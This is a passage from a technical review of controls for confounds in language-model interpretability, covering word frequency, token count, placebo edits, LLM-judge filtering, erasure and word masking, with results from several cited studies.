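| Negation | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 | −0.03, −0.01 |

Erasure reduced the sensitivity by more than half in every setting where the sensitivity was substantial, but didn't eliminate it. Balanced training mostly eliminated it on average, though individual restaurant reviews still shifted considerably. Among Qwen probes trained on balanced data, the median average shift was 0.07, but the median absolute shift was 0.25. Balanced training therefore protects an average over many pairs better than it protects a single pair.

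It also can't separate a concept from a nuisance variable with a similar direction in the activations. In simulated data where the concept and the nuisance variable were unrelated, Klein increased the cosine between their directions. The probes' nuisance sensitivity rose by 0.83 to 0.87, while their AUROC changed by at most 0.03. If formality and rarity have similar directions in a model, balancing the training texts for word frequency may not be enough to separate them.

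Both methods would be fairly easy to apply to frequency and token count. They need each training text to be labeled for the nuisance, but they don't need edited pairs, and a program can produce the labels from a word list and the model's tokenizer.

The same labels can help choose between probes. Klein calculated the AUROC using only texts in which concept and nuisance disagree, such as biographies of female surgeons and male nurses. For formality and rarity, these would be formal texts with common words and plain texts with rare ones. When erased probes were among the candidates, choosing by this measure instead of ordinary accuracy lowered $\mathrm{CF}_N$ by 0.04 to 0.34 in every setting and both models. Ordinary AUROC fell by an average of at most 0.007. The measure needs an ordinary accuracy check too, because a score that detects only the absence of the nuisance would rank these texts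 perfectly.

### What the judges let through

Controls based on edits depend on the edits doing what the researcher intended. To test the judges, Klein took edits they had accepted, added a known error to each, and submitted them again. Klein used 50 examples of each type of error per setting.

| Added error | Share that both judges accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 86–94% |
| Occupation changed | 0% |
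| Text garbled | 0–10% |
| Opinion reversed | 6–8% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 16–18% |
| Contradictory gender cues | 18% |
| Minor fact changed | 52–88% |

The judges caught most serious errors. The last row is less worrying than it looks, because the rule allowed minor changes of fact. The second judge mattered most for changes in strength, since gpt-oss-120b alone accepted 58% to 68% of them. Such changes can occur in pairs like "love" and "adore", because a rarer synonym often also expresses a stronger feeling.

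For the restaurant reviews, which had human labels, filtering raised the share of correct pairs from 83% to 94%. But the judges also rejected half of the correct edits, so the accepted pairs may not be typical.

None of the added errors concerned frequency or token count. A judge who asks whether the meaning and fluency have changed has no reason to reject a natural-sounding synonym that is a hundred times rarer than the original word. A researcher needs a separate program to check frequency and token count.

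### How large should a placebo be?

A control edit that changes very little can make almost any other edit look meaningful. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing each edit that introduced errors, such as contradictions or reversed causes, with the most heavily rewritten paraphrase of the same texts. The paraphrases kept the original claims and logic.

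MAUVE compares two collections of texts using a language model's activations. Scores here are given as the number of standard deviations above the value for two random sets of human texts. With activations from GPT-2, contradictions scored 27.6, barely more than paraphrases at 27.3, while reversed causes scored only 23.1. Without the paraphrases, a researcher could easily have concluded that MAUVE detects contradictions.

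Liu and colleagues then used activations from a larger model, a prompt that asks about coherence, and a different distance measure. Contradictions now scored 84.3 and paraphrases 6.0. They counted an error type as detected only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its score and the paraphrase score was above zero. The experiment compares collections of texts rather than individual pairs, but the same rule could apply to counterfactual pairs. A concept edit should change the measurement more than an equally extensive edit that preserves the concept.

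### A proposal for frequency and token-count placebos

A placebo edit should match the concept edit in the properties suspected of confounding the comparison, such as word frequency and tokenization. The design proposed below adapts Klein's placebos and is not a published method.

For each concept edit, the researcher calculates the change in log frequency, $\Delta F$, and in token count, $\Delta K$. The researcher then returns to the original text and replaces a neutral word with a synonym that is rarer by the same amount, splits into the same number of extra tokens, or both. The table applies this to the earlier formality example, in which the probe responds to rarity and token count but not to formality. It uses invented numbers and assumes that changing any word adds 0.02 to the score.

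| Edit | $\Delta F$ | $\Delta K$ | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain to formal | −1.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary placebo | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Rarity placebo | −1.5 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Token-count placebo | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Combined placebo | −1.5 | 1 | 0.42 |

Subtracting the ordinary placebo leaves an apparent formality effect of 0.40. Subtracting the combined placebo leaves zero, which is correct. The researcher can also combine the separate placebos:

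$$\hat{\tau} = 0.42 - 0.32 - 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.$$

The other two placebos each include the effect of changing a word, so subtracting both removes that effect twice, and adding back the ordinary placebo corrects for this. Using separate placebos shows which nuisance is responsible, but it assumes that the nuisances' effects add up. It is also less precise because it combines four averages instead of two. If each average has an independent standard error of 0.04, the estimate has a standard error of 0.08 with the separate placebos and 0.057 with the combined one.

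Researchers can subtract the change caused by the placebos from the change caused by the concept edits when they measure probe scores or positions along a concept vector, because these measures have a sign. They can't do this with distances, because the two changes can point in different directions. With distances, they can only check whether concept edits move the activations further than the combined placebos do.

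The hardest part is finding suitable words, because a $\Delta F$ of −1.5 requires a synonym about 30 times rarer than the original. Many such synonyms are also more formal, which makes them unsuitable for a formality placebo. First names offer more choice, since replacing a common name with a rare one from the same demographic group barely changes the meaning, and names of similar frequency can have different token counts. But names also suggest age and social class, and a rare name may not affect the activations in the same way as a rare verb.

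Replacing the concept word with a rarer synonym keeps the edit at the right position. In the illustrative figures for frequency matching, "adore" was 2.1 lower than "love" on the Zipf scale and had one more token, so replacing "love" with "adore" could partly reproduce the change in frequency and token count from "love" to "abhor". "Adore" is also stronger than "love", so the result would include some effect of intensity.

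Filtering pairs with a judge can undo the matching. In Klein's four settings, the stricter judge accepted only 46% to 72% of the ordinary synonym placebos, often because it found the new wording less fluent. It would probably reject rare synonyms more often than common ones, so the researcher should recalculate $\Delta F$ and $\Delta K$ for the pairs that remain after filtering.

### Can words alone explain the result?

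Another control is to measure how well a classifier performs without activations. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) calculated concept vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty. Language models wrote matched stories for the two sides of each pair, with the same characters and starting situation.

The vocabulary still differed between the two sides. In the English stories about admitting or hiding an error, "sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 stories on one side and in none on the other. Scherbakov and colleagues represented each story by its words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to those found in fewer stories. They averaged these representations for each side, subtracted one average from the other, and used the difference to classify new stories.

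This word-only classifier had a median AUROC of 0.986 across the 1,036 pairs and scored above 0.90 on 92% of them. After the researchers removed 107 common function words, the median was still 0.984. The concept vectors, calculated from 128 stories per side, had median AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997 in three models. The two tests used different samples of stories, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a high AUROC on such stories can't show that a concept vector represents more than vocabulary.

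It can't show the opposite either, because a vector may not depend on the words that would be sufficient. To test this directly, Scherbakov and colleagues selected ten pairs and found the 30 most distinctive words for each side. They replaced all 60 words with random generic nouns such as "thing" and "place", then recalculated the concept vectors from Qwen3-8B's activations. As a control, they replaced 60 other words.

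At layer 21 of 36, eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The exceptions were universalism (0.91) and a pair about utilitarian reasoning (0.78). In the control, the similarity was always at least 0.98. Layers 18 and 24 gave similar results. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that for most of the tested pairs, the vector represents the concept and not just its characteristic vocabulary.

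This is evidence against the view that concept vectors are mostly lists of typical words. If a vector depended mainly on "sorry" and a few similar words, replacing them should have changed its direction much more. Many of the control words probably appeared less often in the stories than the distinctive words, so the control may have changed less text. That would exaggerate the effect of masking the distinctive words and make the high similarities more convincing.

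But masking can remove a sizable part of a vector even when the cosine is 0.95. If the original vector is the sum of a part that survives masking and a perpendicular part that disappears, a cosine of 0.95 means that the lost part was 33% as long as the surviving one. At 0.78, it was 80% as long. The cosine also ignores length, so masking could shorten a vector considerably without changing the cosine.

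The test is even less informative about frequency. If one side uses rarer words throughout, masking 60 words still leaves the difference in hundreds of others. A direct check would classify the stories using only their average log word frequency and token count. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that a simple classifier can't separate the two sides using these features. A high AUROC would mean that the concept vector might contain these differences, but it wouldn't prove that it does.

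In the same paper, concept vectors became stable with fewer stories when the two sides used more different words. A prediction based on five statistics about the words had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.67 with the vectors' measured stability, so vocabulary matters at least for how easily researchers can find a direction. But a token's position along the concept vector depended less on the token's own word in later layers. The correlation with how typical that word was of either side fell from 0.36 near the input to 0.075 at the output. The correlation with how typical the preceding words were was 0.44 at layer 22. The middle layers therefore seem to represent what the text has expressed so far, although this still includes the words it used.

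### Rewriting both texts

One control is masking, which removes particular words. Another is double rewriting, which removes traces of the editor by comparing a first rewrite with a second one that changes the concept back. Reber and colleagues did this with film reviews.

GPT-4o's typo corrections were easy to cancel because the first rewrite removes all the typos, leaving none for the second to correct. A tendency to use rare words may be harder to cancel if each rewrite makes the vocabulary a little rarer.

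Suppose the first rewrite lowers log frequency by 0.3, the second lowers it by another 0.1, and words that express the concept are 0.5 lower than words that don't. The table shows the average frequency difference, always calculated as the text with the concept minus the text without it.

| Original text | Original and one rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| With the concept | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Without the concept | −0.8 | −0.4 |
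| Average | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Double rewriting reduces the editor's contribution from 0.3 to 0.1 in either direction. As with single rewrites, using equal numbers of originals with and without the concept cancels the remaining 0.1 but leaves the −0.5 from the concept's vocabulary, so matching or a rarity placebo is still needed. The second rewrite can also introduce new errors. Reber and colleagues publish random samples of their texts, rewrites and rewrites of rewrites so that readers can check them.

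Another option is to have the editor write a version for each value of the concept, including the value the text already has, which is how *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* defines its editor. Every version then goes through the editor once, though the editor may return one of them almost unchanged. One of the paper's methods assumes that leftover differences in length, fluency and phrasing affect the probability of every version equally. This assumption fails if one version needs only a small substitution and another needs a longer or clumsier rewrite.

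The paper's check for such problems could also be useful for activations. It converts the probabilities that the model gives to the edited versions into weights that add up to 1, and it issues a warning if the median weight for one value is above 0.8. With two versions, a weight of 0.8 corresponds to a difference of only two bits in total surprisal. Splitting a word into several tokens can add more than one bit by itself, so the check is quite sensitive. But a warning doesn't identify the cause, since one version may describe something more common.

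Double rewriting uses the same editor throughout, so it can't reveal editing habits that depend on the concept, but adding a second editor can. In the study by Scherbakov and colleagues, two language models each wrote half of the stories. For the typical concept, the vectors from the two halves had a cosine similarity of about 0.87, which is an angle of about 30 degrees. Vectors from two random halves of the same size had a similarity of at least 0.994, so the drop must come from the change of model and not from the number of stories. A vector from one model's stories still classified the other's with a median AUROC of at least 0.993, so classification performance alone didn't reveal the difference in direction.

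### Comparing the controls

The controls address different errors. The last column of the table illustrates this by showing whether each control would expose or prevent the mistake in the case of the formality probe that responds only to rarity and token count.

| Control | Detects or removes | Misses | Formality probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge filtering | changed meaning, broken text | frequency, token count | no |
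| Ordinary synonym placebo | effect of changing any word | nuisances that the synonyms don't change | no |
| Matched placebo (proposed) | effect of the matched change in rarity and token count | nuisances that nobody matched | yes |
| Balanced training | correlation with a labelled nuisance | overlapping directions, unlabelled nuisances | mostly, if rarity and token count have labels |
| Erasure | average direction of a labelled nuisance | what remains outside that direction | partly, if they have labels |
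| Word-only baseline | vocabulary that separates the two sides | whether the activations depend on it | a warning only |
| Word masking | dependence on particular words | differences spread over many words | depends on how many rare words it replaces |
| Double rewriting | editing habits shared by both versions | vocabulary that comes with the concept | no |

Ordinary placebos, judges and double rewriting could all give reassuring results for this probe, but their agreement would add little evidence because none of them changes word rarity or token count independently of formality.

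Controls from other kinds of experiment fill some of the gaps. Token injection tests whether a word is enough to activate a feature, and adding filler of the same length measures the effect of extra tokens without introducing a rarer word. Transfer tests check whether components found with common words also work for rare ones. Transfer tests examine the model's computation, so the activations may still differ with word frequency even when the components transfer.
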